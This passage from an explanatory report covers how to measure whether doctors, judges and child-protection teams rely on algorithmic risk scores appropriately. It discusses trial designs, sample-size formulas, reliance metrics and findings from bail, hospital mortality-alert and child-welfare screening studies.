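| Show the flag in a random half of cases | Withholding some warnings | Experts apply what they learn from the tool to the other half, so influence looks too small |
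| Run the model silently before launch | Months of delay | Patients, staff or practices change between the two periods |
| Study an outage | Very little | There are few cases, and other systems may have failed too |
| Compare cases just above and below the threshold | Many cases with scores near the threshold | The result may not apply to higher scores |

Randomising the display gives the most credible answer, because chance alone decides which cases have a visible flag. Researchers have also used it for child-protection decisions in Colorado. But if a hospital leaves the screen blank in the other half of cases, a doctor may assume that the model rated the patient low-risk, and then her decision is not unaided. A message that the score is unavailable avoids this. In Dane County, the case number determined whether there was a printout, so a missing one gave no false reassurance.

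The same experts usually decide cases both with and without the tool, so using it can change their unaided decisions. A judge who repeatedly sees the tool give weight to missed hearings may start giving them more weight in every case. The judge's unaided agreement rate would then rise towards the aided rate, making the tool seem less influential than it is. Assigning the tool by ward or courtroom instead of by case reduces this risk but requires many more cases.

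Withholding a warning may be unacceptable if a patient could die within hours. A hospital can instead run the model for a few months before launch, storing the flags without showing them to doctors. It also needs to record the doctors' own risk ratings during this period. It should ask about unflagged patients too, as the Brigham researchers did, because doctors asked only about flagged patients would soon work out why.

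Suppose a hospital's tool flags high-risk patients in the autumn without showing doctors the flags, and doctors rate 68% of those patients as high risk. In the winter, the hospital starts showing the flags, and the figure rises to 80%. The flags may have influenced the doctors, or the winter patients may have been more obviously ill. Introducing the tool on different wards at different times helps separate these explanations, because the hospital can compare wards with the tool to wards still waiting for it in the same month. Ben-Michael and colleagues note that earlier studies of risk tools used such staggered introductions, as well as comparisons of cases just above and just below a score threshold.

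An outage is like a short, unplanned silent run. If the hospital can calculate the missing scores afterwards, it can find out which patients would have been flagged and how often doctors judged them high risk unaided. But a failure that stops the alerts may also stop laboratory results from reaching the ward, which would make doctors miss patients they would normally recognise. After years with the tool, doctors may also have lost some of their skill at spotting these patients. An outage shows how they would cope if the tool were withdrawn now, so a hospital that wants to know how they worked before they had it needs a silent run from before launch.

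Researchers can use ordinary records to estimate a flag's effect by comparing patients who score just below and just above the threshold. If the threshold is 25%, patients who score 24% and 26% are probably very similar, but only the latter are flagged. If doctors judge 50% of the first group and 62% of the second high risk, the flag appears to add about 12 percentage points. This works only if the hospital records judgements about unflagged patients, and if nothing else changes at the threshold, such as an automatic referral. The estimate may also be too high, because doctors who are used to the tool may be reassured when no flag appears. It is also of little use for patients who score 80%, whom doctors would probably consider high risk without any help.

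### How a first answer affects the second

Asking experts for their own judgement before showing them the flag seems the most direct method, since it gives an unaided and an aided answer for the same patient. Of the 22 studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 20 asked for an answer before showing the advice and 4 showed the advice at once; some did both. Hospitals usually show the flag at once, so results from experiments that ask for a judgement first may not apply directly to the ward.

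Answering before seeing advice changes how people respond to it. *Knowing About Knowing* (He, Kuiper and Gadiraju, 2023) cites earlier experiments in which answering first reduced people's acceptance of wrong advice. That may be a good reason to have doctors answer first, but it also means that the measured influence of a flag could be smaller than if doctors saw it from the start.

In *Beyond AI advice*, Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026) show that people often keep their first answer when an AI disagrees with it. They analysed ten datasets on tasks that included diagnosing skin cancer, spotting deepfakes and predicting rearrest. People who disagreed with the AI changed their answer only 34% of the time when the AI was right and 20% when it was wrong. A second person who had not seen the AI's advice agreed with the AI in 71% of the disputed cases where it was right and 53% of those where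 it was wrong.

Commitment to a first answer probably explains only part of this gap. Someone who thinks a mole looks harmless may have reasons that no advice would change, while the second person has not yet formed a view. The order also does not always matter. In an experiment on predicting rearrest, Fogliato and colleagues found no clear difference in accuracy between participants who saw the tool's prediction at once and those who answered before seeing it.

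Asking for a first answer can also make the flag seem more influential than it was. A doctor who knows that the model's answer is coming may answer carelessly at first and think properly only afterwards, so some of her changes of mind would be due to the extra thought. Researchers can check for this by asking some participants to reconsider without showing them any advice. They can also have a different doctor judge the case without the flag, which leaves the first doctor's decision undisturbed but takes up a colleague's time.

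### How many flags a study needs

A study of influence needs enough flagged cases to distinguish the aided rate from the unaided one. With p₁ and p₂ for the two rates, the usual formula for the number of flags in each group is:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

The 1.96 corresponds to a 5% significance level, and the 0.84 gives the study an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it exists. With the Dane County rates of 43.3% and 51.6%, the study would need about 560 flags per group. Even rounding the rates to 43% and 52% would reduce this to about 480. An influence half as large would require roughly four times as many flags.

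The interim Dane County data had only 344 and 335 flags, which gave about a 59% chance of detecting an influence of 8.3 points. Small studies that find a significant effect tend to overestimate it, so the true influence may well have been smaller.

Only flagged cases count towards the 560. The tool recommended cash bail in 36% of cases in Dane County, so a similar trial would need about 3,100 cases in total. A hospital that flags one patient in ten would need about 11,200 patients.

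The study needs even more flags if it assigns the tool to some doctors and not others, instead of assigning it by patient. Some doctors agree with most flags and others with few, so 20 answers from one doctor contain less information than one answer from each of 20 doctors. The number of flags needed rises by a factor of 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of flags per doctor and ρ is the intraclass correlation, the share of the variation in agreement that comes from differences between doctors. With 20 flags per doctor and a correlation of 0.05, this factor is 1.95, and the study would need about 1,090 flags per group, from about 55 doctors.

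Randomising patients avoids most of this increase, because each doctor has patients in both groups. But a study with only a few doctors can't show how other doctors would respond, however many flags it includes.

Asking experts for their answer before showing them the flag introduces distortion, but it requires far fewer cases because each patient serves as their own comparison. If 8.3% of answers changed towards the flag and none changed away from it, roughly 100 flags could be enough.

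### Agreement and switch fractions

Studies in which people make their own decision before seeing the AI's advice often report two figures. The agreement fraction is the share of final decisions that match the advice, and the switch fraction is the share of decisions that people change after seeing it. Raees and Papangelis found each figure in 8 of the 22 studies they reviewed. They included only studies that measured whether people relied on AI appropriately, so their count does not show how common the two figures are in research generally.

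In the study by Berger and colleagues, most of the agreement with the AI existed before people saw its advice. Their initial answers matched the AI's in about 67% of cases. After seeing the advice, they switched to the AI's answer in about 10% of all cases, which brought the agreement fraction to roughly 77%, assuming that nobody who initially agreed changed their mind.

Some researchers divide the number of switches by the number of initial disagreements instead of by all decisions. On that basis, people in these datasets switched about 29% of the time. The same switching could therefore be reported as either 10% or 29%, and readers can't tell which measure was used unless the report gives the denominator. Neither the agreement fraction nor the switch fraction shows whether people were right to follow the advice.

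### Separating too much reliance from reliance in the wrong cases

Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, define reliance as the probability that a person chooses the AI's recommendation when it differs from their own:

reliance level = P(final decision = AI's recommendation | AI's recommendation ≠ person's own)

Cases where the expert's own judgment already matches the system's recommendation do not count, because the final decision would be the same whichever one the expert followed. The 15% figure from Dane County estimates how often the judge followed a high-risk recommendation after initially leaning the other way, assuming the PSA never led the judge to reject a recommendation that matched the judge's own view.

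A reliance level is not good or bad in itself, so Guo and colleagues compare people with an ideal decision-maker who makes the best possible use of the available information. They measure the shortfall in correct decisions or whatever else is at stake.

Suppose a doctor and a model disagree about 100 patients, and exactly one of them is right about each patient. Fifty are surgical patients, and the model is right about 40 of them. The other fifty have long medical histories that the doctor knows well, and the model is right about 15 of them. The doctor follows the model for 30 surgical patients and 10 of the others, so her reliance level is 40%. Within each type of patient, she can't tell when the model is more likely to be right.

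| How the doctor decides | Correct decisions out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Always follows her own judgement | 45 |
| Always follows the model | 55 |
| Follows the model for 30 surgical patients and 10 others | 59 |
| Follows the model for 40 surgical patients | 69 |
| Follows the model for all 50 surgical patients and no others | 75 |

The baseline is 55 correct decisions, the most that always following the same source can achieve. The ideal decision-maker gets 75 right, so combining the doctor's judgement with the model's could add at most 20 correct decisions, of which the doctor achieves 4.

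Guo and colleagues divide the remaining 16 into two losses. If the doctor had chosen the best 40 cases in which to follow the model, she would still have got 69 right, 6 short of the ideal. These 6 are the reliance loss, which comes from following the model too rarely or too often. The other 10 are the discrimination loss, which comes from following it in the wrong cases. The losses are 30% and 50% of the possible gain of 20. Encouraging this doctor to accept more flags could recover at most the reliance loss, unless she also learned which flags to accept.

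The distinction changed the interpretation of an experiment by Bansal and colleagues, in which people answered law school admission questions with AI advice. The researchers suspected that explanations had not helped because they led people to rely on the AI too much. Guo and colleagues reanalysed the data and found that people did rely on it more than was ideal, but that this lowered their performance very little. Most of the loss came from accepting the AI's answers to the wrong questions, so accepting fewer answers overall would not have helped much.

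They also reanalysed the experiment on deceptive hotel reviews, whose researchers had measured trust by how often participants accepted the AI's predictions. The AI was right about 87% of the time, while unaided participants did little better than chance. Participants would have done better by accepting every prediction, and combining their judgement with the AI's could have added almost nothing. A high acceptance rate was desirable in that experiment, but it would be dangerous with a model that was often wrong about cases the expert understood.

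Hospitals would find it hard to calculate these losses because they would need to know the doctor's judgement before she saw the flag, as well as the right answer for each patient. They would also need to estimate what an ideal decision-maker could achieve, which is difficult when every patient's record is different. So Guo and colleagues calculate an upper limit by treating each case as unique, and a lower limit by grouping similar cases.

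The definition also assumes that the expert forms her own judgement before considering the tool's advice. A doctor who looks at the flag before examining the patient may never form an independent judgement, in which case there is no disagreement from which to calculate her reliance.

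## Detecting use that agreement does not show

Randomly hiding a tool's output can show whether the tool makes experts agree with it more often, but it can miss other effects. For example, an expert may use a risk score to decide what to ask about a case, then make a decision the score alone would not suggest. The best evidence of this comes from child protection, where staff often have only minutes to decide whether to investigate a report of abuse or neglect.

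### A trial in Colorado

*Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2026) describes a trial in a large Colorado county. When someone phones the county's hotline about a child, a team of about five social workers usually discusses the report the next weekday morning. The team must decide unanimously whether to send an investigator. Teams sent an investigator for about 30% of the children in the trial. Many of the other families never learn that anyone reported them.

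The tool gave each child a score from 1 to 20 for the risk of removal to foster care within two years. A child who scored 1 had less than a 0.5% chance of removal, compared with 14% for a score of 15 and 48% for a score of 20. The model relied mostly on the household's past contact with child protection and did not use the new allegation. Workers could already look up nearly all the information behind the score, but the tool condensed it into one number.

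The trial ran from November 2020 to March 2022 and included 4,681 children. The researchers randomly assigned whether teams could see a child's score. They randomised by mother instead of by report, so a family stayed in the same group if someone reported it again. Managers encouraged teams to consult the score but did not require it. Teams recorded the score in their notes in 73% of the cases where it was available, and they may have looked at it in others without recording it.

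The tool issued no flags, but an evaluator could treat any score of 16 or more as a flag and an investigation as agreement. Without the score, teams investigated high-scoring and low-scoring children at about the same rate, and this pattern barely changed when they could see it. The flag agreement rate would therefore have been roughly 30% whether or not teams could see the score. An evaluator with only these figures might conclude that teams looked at the score and then ignored it.

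Yet the children whose scores were available went on to have 21% fewer hospital admissions for injuries. Grimon and Mills also combined six kinds of hospital visit linked to maltreatment into a "harm index", which was 0.05 standard deviations lower in this group. Teams did not investigate more children overall, so the number of investigations cannot explain the improvement.

### How decisions can change while the rate stays the same

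Suppose a team would investigate 30 of 100 high-scoring children without the score. With the score, it still investigates 30, but it drops 10 of the original children and adds 10 others from the 100. Influence here is zero, even though the score changed 20 decisions.

If a is the unaided agreement rate and b is the rate with the flag shown, the share of decisions that changed must lie within these limits:

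|b − a| ≤ share changed ≤ the smaller of (a + b) and (2 − a − b)

When both rates are 30%, the share could be from 0% to 60%. In the Dane County bail trial, the rates were 43.3% and 51.6%, so the share could be from 8.3% to 94.9%. A larger trial would estimate the two rates more precisely but would not narrow this range.

Grimon and Mills looked for such exchanges by examining what happened to the children whom teams chose not to investigate. Because of random assignment, the children referred to teams with the score and to teams without it should have been in about equal danger to begin with. If the children passed over by teams with the score came to less harm, those teams had probably become better at recognising who was safe. The harm index for these children was 0.06 standard deviations lower, although the difference was significant only at the 10% level.

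Investigators also found injuries on about 11% of the children whom teams selected with the score, compared with 6% of those selected without it. The investigators did not normally see the score, so the teams' choices are the most likely explanation for the difference.

The clearest sign that the score changed which children teams investigated comes from the 1,320 children who scored between 16 and 20. Without the score, the children teams investigated had less harm in their recent hospital records, which the teams could not see, than the children they passed over, by 0.24 standard deviations. With the score, this gap disappeared. Teams were no more likely to investigate a high-scoring child than before, but they seem to have chosen different high-scoring children.

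### What the teams may have done with the score

Grimon and Mills think the score meant teams no longer had to piece together a family's history and could concentrate on information the model lacked. A team that sees a score of 17 already knows the family has a troubled record. It can then ask whether anything has changed, who has custody, and whether the new allegation fits the old pattern.

The notes give this explanation some support. When the score was available, teams were 4.1 percentage points more likely to mention siblings or custody (p = 0.059). They were also 4.3 points more likely to use words about timing, such as "new", "prior" or "immediate" (p = 0.039). The reduction in harm was concentrated in difficult cases, including those with uncertainty in the notes and those that teams discussed for at least 15 minutes.

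These are small changes in wording, and the researchers chose the word lists with their explanation in mind. They also used a method that did not depend on those lists, sorting the notes into 131 topics by computer and testing whether the topics could predict if a team had access to the score. The area under the curve was about 0.55, where 0.5 is guessing. Discussions probably changed, but not by much, or not in ways that were recorded in the notes.

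Teams also had good reasons not to investigate every high-scoring child. State law requires an investigation for some allegations whatever the score, and does not allow one when the allegation does not meet the legal definition of abuse or neglect. Among children with the highest score, 30% had been the subject of an investigation in the previous year, so another might have added little even if they were at high risk.

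It is less clear whether the number itself mattered, because any score on the screen might have reminded teams to think about family history. For 11% of the children assigned to have a score, teams tried to open it and found it temporarily unavailable. These children did about as well as the control group, which suggests that trying to consult the tool was not enough to help. But few children were in this situation, and the comparison does not test whether a less accurate score would have helped as much.

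### How far to trust the Colorado result

The evidence that children came to less harm is encouraging but not strong. The 21% fall in injury admissions has a p-value of 0.068, and its 95% interval runs from a fall of about 43% to a rise of about 2%. The harm index was significant at the 5% level (p = 0.046), but none of its six components was significant on its own, and the researchers had not specified before the trial how they would combine them. Hospital visits are also an imperfect measure of maltreatment, and the trial found no clear change in repeat reports or removals to foster care.

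The results have also changed between versions. An earlier version of *Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2025) reported a 29% fall in injury admissions among 3,431 children. The 2026 analysis reports a 21% fall among all 4,681, including children who entered the trial late and had little time to be admitted. Grimon and Mills argue, plausibly, that including these children makes the effect look smaller than it is, but 21% is the safer figure to quote because it does not depend on leaving them out.

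A still earlier draft reported instead that teams with the score became less likely to investigate high-scoring families and more likely to investigate low-scoring ones, as if they were going against the tool. The shift was small (p = 0.098) and depended on 544 children whose cases had gone to overflow meetings. Grimon and Mills later confirmed from the notes that workers in those meetings had not consulted the tool, so they removed these children from the analysis, and the shift disappeared.

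Removing the cases in which nobody looked at the score was reasonable, since an unseen score cannot have discouraged anyone from investigating. But the researchers made this correction after seeing the results, and the original finding had already led to elaborate explanations of why social workers would defy an algorithm. Before explaining a surprising agreement rate, an evaluator should check that the experts included in it could see the tool.

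### Different results in other counties

*Predictive Risk Scores in the Public Sector* (Baron, Ghosh and Lombardo, 2026) reports a similar trial in Northampton County that did find more action on high-risk cases. The trial randomised whether supervisors saw a risk score alongside the usual records for 4,752 child referrals over 14 months. With the score, the children at highest predicted risk were more likely to receive services or enter foster care, while little changed for the others. There were also fewer later reports of maltreatment. A measure of agreement based on services or placements would have detected the increased action on high-risk cases.

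Recordings from Douglas County, Colorado, show how a score can have little effect even when staff discuss it. *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?* (Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues, 2026) uses transcripts of 41 team meetings covering 207 reports. Only some teams had access to a score, and those teams were told to discuss the report and reach an initial view before looking at the score.

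When the score matched their view, the workers accepted it without question. They found middling scores unhelpful, and one called a 12 "a very neutral number for me". When a score contradicted them, they usually explained why they thought the tool was wrong. They dismissed a 19, for example, because the family's problems were "from the past" and the agency had already investigated them.

A high score changed the decision in only two cases. In one, a team had decided not to investigate an allegation of physical abuse, but a score of 16 led a worker to ask again whether scratching could have caused the child's cuts. In the other, a child already had an open case, and the team had seen no need to act on a new allegation of sexual abuse. After seeing a score of 20, they contacted the colleagues handling the open case and proposed a joint investigation.

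Many of the 207 reports had no score on display, so the two changes do not amount to a rate of 2 in 207. The workers also knew that researchers were recording them. Eiermann and colleagues found no association between scores and decisions, but they cite a larger trial of the same tool in which access to scores made workers slightly more likely to investigate high-risk reports. An effect of that size would be easy to miss in 41 meetings.

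In *Predictive Algorithms in the Frontlines of the Administrative State*, Haim and Vaithianathan (2026) studied a large county in the western United States where, for technical reasons, only teams meeting in the morning could see the score. They conclude that the score reduced investigations of low-risk reports without increasing investigations of high-risk ones. They also found that teams consulted the score more often over time, while its effects faded. Workers may have learned to anticipate the score or kept opening it out of habit.

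This study is much weaker than the trials. Morning teams investigated 48% of reports and afternoon teams 37%, but the two groups handled somewhat different cases. Researchers usually address this by comparing how each group changed after the tool arrived, and the paper presents its analysis as such a comparison. However, it also reports that unreliable timestamps made it impossible to separate morning from afternoon meetings before the launch. The paper is inconsistent about whether investigations of low-risk reports rose or fell, and estimates in its appendix imply a rise of about five points for high-risk reports. It supports the need to check a tool's effects over time more strongly than it supports any particular finding about those effects.

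### What might explain the differences

| County | What staff decided | When they saw the score | Result for high-risk cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colorado trial county | Whether to investigate | Before the main discussion | Similar investigation rate, but apparently different children |
| Douglas County | Whether to investigate | After an initial decision | Two decisions changed in the recorded meetings |
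| Western county | Whether to investigate, and how formally | During morning meetings | No clear change |
| Northampton County | Which cases needed closer scrutiny | Alongside case records | More services and foster-care placements |

The type of decision probably matters. The decision to investigate depends heavily on the new allegation, which the Colorado score did not take into account. A family's history may matter more when a supervisor decides how closely to watch a case or what help to offer. Legal rules and limited staff also leave screening teams with less freedom to act on a high score.

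When teams see the score may also matter. In the Colorado trial, teams heard the allegation, looked at the score and then talked, so the score could influence the discussion. In Douglas County, teams had already talked and had a decision to defend when they saw the score. This fits the experiments in which people who answered before seeing advice often kept their first answer. Showing the score late may protect independent judgement but lose the benefit that Grimon and Mills describe.

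Some of the differences may not be real. Only about 2% of the Colorado children entered foster care during the trial, and Grimon and Mills estimate that they had about a 20% chance of detecting a 15% change in removals. Placements of high-risk children could have risen undetected in Colorado too. No study has varied the type of decision and the timing of the score within one agency, so their separate effects are unknown.

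The trials in Northampton County and Colorado both found signs that children were safer. In Northampton County, the score seems to have worked partly by directing more help to high-risk children. In Colorado, it seems to have helped teams distinguish between children with similar scores. An evaluator who counted only agreement would probably rate the tool a success in Northampton County and a failure in Colorado.

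### Allegheny County's default

*Algorithms, Humans, and Racial Disparities in Child Protection Systems* (Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan, 2026) describes the Allegheny Family Screening Tool, which Allegheny County introduced in August 2016 for reports that mainly allege neglect. If a report scores above 17 and involves a child aged 16 or under, the screen shows a "High Risk Protocol" notice instead of the score. The default is then to investigate, and a screener who disagrees needs a supervisor's approval.

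The tool also shows a low-risk notice when the score is below 11 and no child is under 12. The notice recommends against investigating, but staff can override it without approval, so rejecting a high-risk flag takes more effort than rejecting a low-risk one. An override rate for high-risk flags would depend on how willing screeners are to ask for approval and how readily supervisors give it, as well as on how much danger either of them thinks the child is in.

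Such a rate would also mean something different in the Colorado trial. Teams there did not investigate about 70% of high-scoring children, but calling this a 70% override rate would be misleading because the tool had not recommended that they investigate. When teams lacked the score, the children scoring 20 whom they did not investigate had a harm index almost 0.6 standard deviations above average, so a default might have helped. Once teams had the score, the figure was only 0.1, so forcing them to investigate all these children would probably have achieved much less.

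Allegheny County has also changed what counts as a flag. The county's Department of Human Services (2024) explains in *Summarizing Recent Research on Predictive Risk Models in Child Welfare* that the model at first predicted both removal from home and re-referral (another report about the same child). Later versions predict only removal, because a high re-referral score could reflect something other than serious abuse or neglect. A screener who rejected an early flag may have expected another report but seen no serious danger, so agreement rates from before and after the change are not comparable.

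The tool also affected some families more than others, which a single agreement rate would not show. Before its introduction, screeners were 11 percentage points more likely to investigate reports involving Black children than those involving White children. The gap narrowed by about 3 points after the launch, mostly among high-risk reports, where the default usually applied. Rittenhouse and colleagues compared decisions before and after the launch, so other changes in the county could have contributed to the narrowing.

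Grimon and Mills found a similar pattern among low-scoring children. Without the score, Colorado teams were 60 percentage points more likely to investigate the Black children in this group than the others, and with it the rates were similar. The trial included only 170 Black children, so the size of this effect is very uncertain.

### When the tool displayed the wrong scores

For a time, a technical fault caused the Allegheny tool to show some incorrect scores. Rittenhouse and colleagues summarise research by De-Arteaga and colleagues, who found that screeners generally moved closer to the tool's scores after its introduction but were less likely to follow the incorrect ones. The screeners were evidently also using other information about the families.

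An error like this lets an evaluator separate the effect of the displayed score from that of everything else the expert knows. In an invented example, screeners investigate 35 of 100 families correctly shown as low-risk and 60 of 100 correctly shown as high-risk. A fault then makes another 100 low-risk families appear high-risk, and screeners investigate 45 of them. If the errors occurred at random, the false scores raised the investigation rate by 10 points, from 35% to 45%. The remaining 15 points, from 45% to 60%, reflect real differences between the families that screeners could see for themselves.

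No agency should deliberately show false scores to children's caseworkers, but one that discovers a fault should keep both the displayed and the corrected scores. The comparison may understate how much screeners normally rely on the tool, because those who notice several absurd scores during the fault may start to distrust the correct ones too.

### Other signs of use

An evaluator who has no such accident to study can still look for evidence of use in ordinary records. The simplest is whether anyone opened the score. If nobody did, the score cannot have affected the decision directly, and agreement must have come from somewhere else. In a randomised trial, this record also helps to estimate the effect of looking:

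effect when experts consult the score ≈ effect of making it available / share of cases in which they consult it

In Colorado, the harm index fell by 0.05 standard deviations when the score was available, and teams recorded consulting it in 73% of cases. Consulting the score therefore lowered the index by about 0.07 standard deviations (0.05 / 0.73), assuming the score made no difference in the other 27%. If teams sometimes consulted it without recording that they had, the true effect was smaller.

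Outside a trial, comparing cases where staff opened the score with cases where they did not can be misleading. In the western county, teams investigated 46% of the reports for which they had consulted the score and 39% of the others. But only morning teams could see it, and they handled different reports and investigated more of them. Staff may also open a score because a case already worries them. Haim and Vaithianathan found that the effects faded while consultation rose, so frequent opening does not show continued influence either.

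Time spent is harder to interpret. The Douglas County teams took about 12 minutes per report on average, with a range of 1 to 40. A team that finishes sooner with a score may have deferred to it, or may have needed less time to review the family's history. In the Colorado trial, the length of discussions did not change significantly, although their content apparently did. Timing each stage separately would be more useful, because a score might shorten the review of past records and lengthen the later stages without changing the total. Eiermann and colleagues timed the stages this way and found that teams spent about 3 minutes on past records, 4.5 on the new report and 3 on their initial deliberation.

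Timing measures also require reliable timestamps. Grimon and Mills had usable times for only 3,754 of the 4,681 children in their study. An agency that wants to use such data should check, before the tool goes live, that its software records when staff open a case, see the score and enter a decision.

Written reasons can show whether experts understand what the tool predicts. Some Douglas County workers expected parents' criminal records to raise the score, although the model did not use them. If such mistakes recurred, an agency could correct them specifically in training. Reasons can also show what information the model lacks, such as a recent divorce or a new step-parent in the home.

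The reasons staff give for a decision are weaker evidence of what caused it. The Douglas County workers often decided first and then looked for a flaw in the score to justify the decision. They never criticised a score that matched their own view. If an agency asks for reasons only when staff override a flag, it will collect many complaints about the tool and learn nothing about why staff accepted the other flags. It would help to ask for reasons in a random sample of agreements too, which would take less work than asking every time.

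Records of what people discussed come closest to showing how they used a score. A transcript can show that someone saw a score of 16 and returned to a question the team had closed. Recording meetings takes effort, however. The researchers in Douglas County filmed 52 meetings and lost 11 of the recordings. Notes take less work, and an agency can search thousands of them, but they leave out much of the conversation and vary with who writes them.

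Even a full transcript cannot show what the team would have decided without the score. A worker may mention the score while repeating a view she already held, or say nothing about it after it has changed her mind. Comparing discussions with and without the score, as Grimon and Mills did, can show that it changed what teams talked about. Finding out whether teams then chose the right children to investigate requires following all the children afterwards, including the ones nobody investigated.

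## Testing agreement against what was right

An expert who uses a tool well accepts its correct flags and rejects the wrong ones. Raees and Papangelis call this appropriate reliance and note that people can also do well with an accurate system by accepting everything it recommends. To tell careful experts from compliant ones, an evaluator needs to know which flags were right as well as which ones the experts accepted.

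### How agreement relates to accuracy

Let p be the positive predictive value, c the share of right flags that experts accept, and w the share of wrong flags that they accept. The flag agreement rate is then

a = pc + (1 − p)w

Experts decide correctly when they accept a right flag or reject a wrong one, so the share of correct decisions on flagged cases is

q = pc + (1 − p)(1 − w)

Many combinations of c and w produce the same agreement rate. Suppose a model has a PPV of 30%, and two teams of doctors each see 1,000 of its flags.

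| | Team A | Team B |
|---|---|---|
| Right flags accepted, of 300 | 285 (95%) | 243 (81%) |
| Wrong flags accepted, of 700 | 525 (75%) | 567 (81%) |
| Flag agreement rate | 81% | 81% |
| Correct decisions | 46% | 38% |
| Share of accepted flags that were right | 35% | 30% |
| Share of rejected flags that were right | 8% | 30% |

The difference c − w measures how well doctors tell correct flags from wrong ones. It is 20 percentage points for Team A and zero for Team B, whose doctors would do as well on average by rejecting 19% of flags at random. It is also zero for the hospitalists in *Using Electronic Health Record Mortality Data to Promote Goals-of-Care Discussions*, who agreed with all 42 flags, both for the 9 patients who died and for the 33 who did not.

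These figures describe groups of patients, so the survival of one patient with a 34% risk of death does not show that the model or the doctor made a mistake. But if patients die as often after doctors reject a flag as after they accept one, the doctors' answers contain no information about who will die. Finding this out takes a fair number of flags. With 100 flags instead of 1,000, the 95% interval for Team A's 20 points would run from about 7 to 33.

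Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2025), in *AI Reliance and Decision Quality*, work out the range of accuracy that is possible at a given agreement rate. For flagged cases, the limits are

|a + p − 1| ≤ q ≤ 1 − |a − p|

If 1,000 flags have a PPV of 30% and doctors agree with 81% of them, between 11% and 49% of the doctors' decisions are correct. At best, they accept all 300 right flags and reject 190 wrong ones, for 490 correct decisions. At worst, all 190 flags they reject are right, and their only correct decisions are the 110 right flags they accept. The doctors could be right about every flag only if their agreement rate equaled the PPV, which here means agreeing with exactly 30% of the flags.

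Schoeffer and colleagues consider only systems that are right more than half the time. With such a system, people who cannot tell right advice from wrong make more correct decisions by agreeing more often. High-risk flags are often wrong more than half the time, in which case agreeing more often leads these people to fewer correct decisions. At a PPV of 30%, a doctor who cannot tell right flags from wrong ones and agrees with a share *a* of them decides correctly in 70% − 0.4*a* of cases. Rejecting every flag would give 70% correct decisions, far more than either team achieved, but would miss all 300 patients who needed attention.

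Counting correct decisions is misleading here because it treats a missed dying patient and an unnecessary conversation as equally bad, whereas the hospital's threshold implies different values. At a 25% risk, there are three wrong flags for every right one, so flagging patients from that risk upwards makes sense if acting on a right flag does three times as much good as acting on a wrong one does harm. Counting 3 points for each right flag accepted and subtracting 1 for each wrong one, Team A scores 285 × 3 − 525 = 330 and Team B scores 162. Accepting all 1,000 flags would score 200. The hospital therefore gains from asking Team A's doctors for their opinion, but it would do better to act on every flag than to ask Team B's.

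Schoeffer and colleagues also propose a score for the quality of reliance, which is 0 when accuracy is at the bottom of its possible range and 1 when it is at the top. Team A would score 0.92 and Team B 0.70. Team B's score looks respectable even though its doctors show no discrimination, because random acceptance at these rates scores 1 − p, which is also 0.70. Anyone who reports the score should include that benchmark, or report c and w instead.

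Agreement can rise because people have become worse at telling good advice from bad. In *An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making*, Jakubik, Schöffer and colleagues (2022) asked 121 people online to decide on 12 loan applications with AI advice that was wrong for four of them. People who also saw the predicted profit or loss from each choice tended to follow the advice more often, especially when it was wrong. This was a small pilot that did not require lending experience, so it shows that the problem can arise but not how often it does among professionals.

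### A mortality alert compared with deaths

Saleska and colleagues compared hospitalists' answers to a mortality alert with what happened to the patients. A deep-learning model flagged inpatients who scored 25% or more, and the alert prompted the hospitalist to consider a goals-of-care discussion. Between December 2020 and December 2024, hospitalists answered 1,830 of the alerts in the study and agreed with 84.3% of those.

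Doctors disagreed with high-risk flags more often when the patient was younger, less severely ill or had certain diagnoses, including COVID-19. Some of this may have been double counting. If a model already takes age into account, a 50-year-old and an 85-year-old with the same score should have about the same risk, so a doctor who discounts the younger patient's score adjusts for age twice. The disagreement over COVID-19 may have been more justified, because the programme began in December 2020 and the disease would hardly appear in older training data.

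Saleska and colleagues then tested two ways of narrowing the list of flagged patients. One kept only those whose flags the doctors had accepted, and the other ignored the doctors and kept only patients who scored 50% or more. Neither did much better than chance at separating patients who died within 30 days from those who survived, with an area under the curve (AUC) of about 0.55 to 0.57. For a yes-or-no answer,

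AUC = (1 + c − w) / 2

so an AUC in this range means that doctors accepted flags for patients who died only about 10 to 14 percentage points more often than flags for patients who lived. If the PPV were 30%, for example, they would have accepted roughly 93% of the right flags and 81% of the wrong ones.

The hospitalists may still have been good at recognising dying patients. The comparison included only patients who had already crossed the 25% threshold, and they are harder to tell apart than patients across a whole ward.

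The flags that doctors accepted identified more of the patients who later died than the 50% threshold did, but they also labelled more survivors as high risk and were less accurate overall. Saleska and colleagues suggest that this trade-off may be preferable when the aim is to prompt conversations about care. They may be right, but a rule that keeps 84% of the flags will catch most of the deaths among flagged patients whoever applies it, and keeping every flag would catch all of them.

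### Why agreement may not have caused the care that followed

When doctors agreed with an alert, the patient was much more likely to have a documented goals-of-care discussion, a palliative care referral and a change of code status (the instruction on whether staff should attempt resuscitation). Saleska and colleagues conclude that agreement was critical for prompting these actions. But a doctor who can see that a patient is dying will probably click "agree" and start the conversation, and might have started it without the alert.

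A hypothetical example shows how large this effect can be. Of 200 flagged patients, 100 look gravely ill at the bedside. Doctors agree with 95 of those flags, and 60% of these patients have a conversation. The other 100 look better. Doctors agree with 70 of their flags, and 10% have a conversation. Within each group, the conversation rate is the same whether or not the doctor agreed. Across both groups, conversations follow 39% of agreements and 17% of disagreements, even though clicking "agree" never caused one.

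Saleska and colleagues tried to deal with this by weighting the data so that patients with accepted and rejected flags had similar recorded characteristics. Weighting can remove bias due to age or diagnosis, but not bias due to something the doctor noticed at the bedside or heard from the family. A trial cannot settle the question directly either, because no one can randomly assign a doctor to agree. A hospital could randomise who sees the flag, but that would measure the effect of the flag, which might influence some doctors without changing their answer.

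The alert was also part of a larger programme, described in *Improving End-of-Life Care through AI-Based Clinical Decision Support* (Saleska, Moore and colleagues, 2025). Across eight hospitals, BJC HealthCare trained more than 300 clinicians, had staff send the alerts person to person and expanded its palliative care teams. Any of these changes could have contributed to the rise in documented discussions, from 1.2% of hospital encounters in 2021 to 6.7% in 2024.

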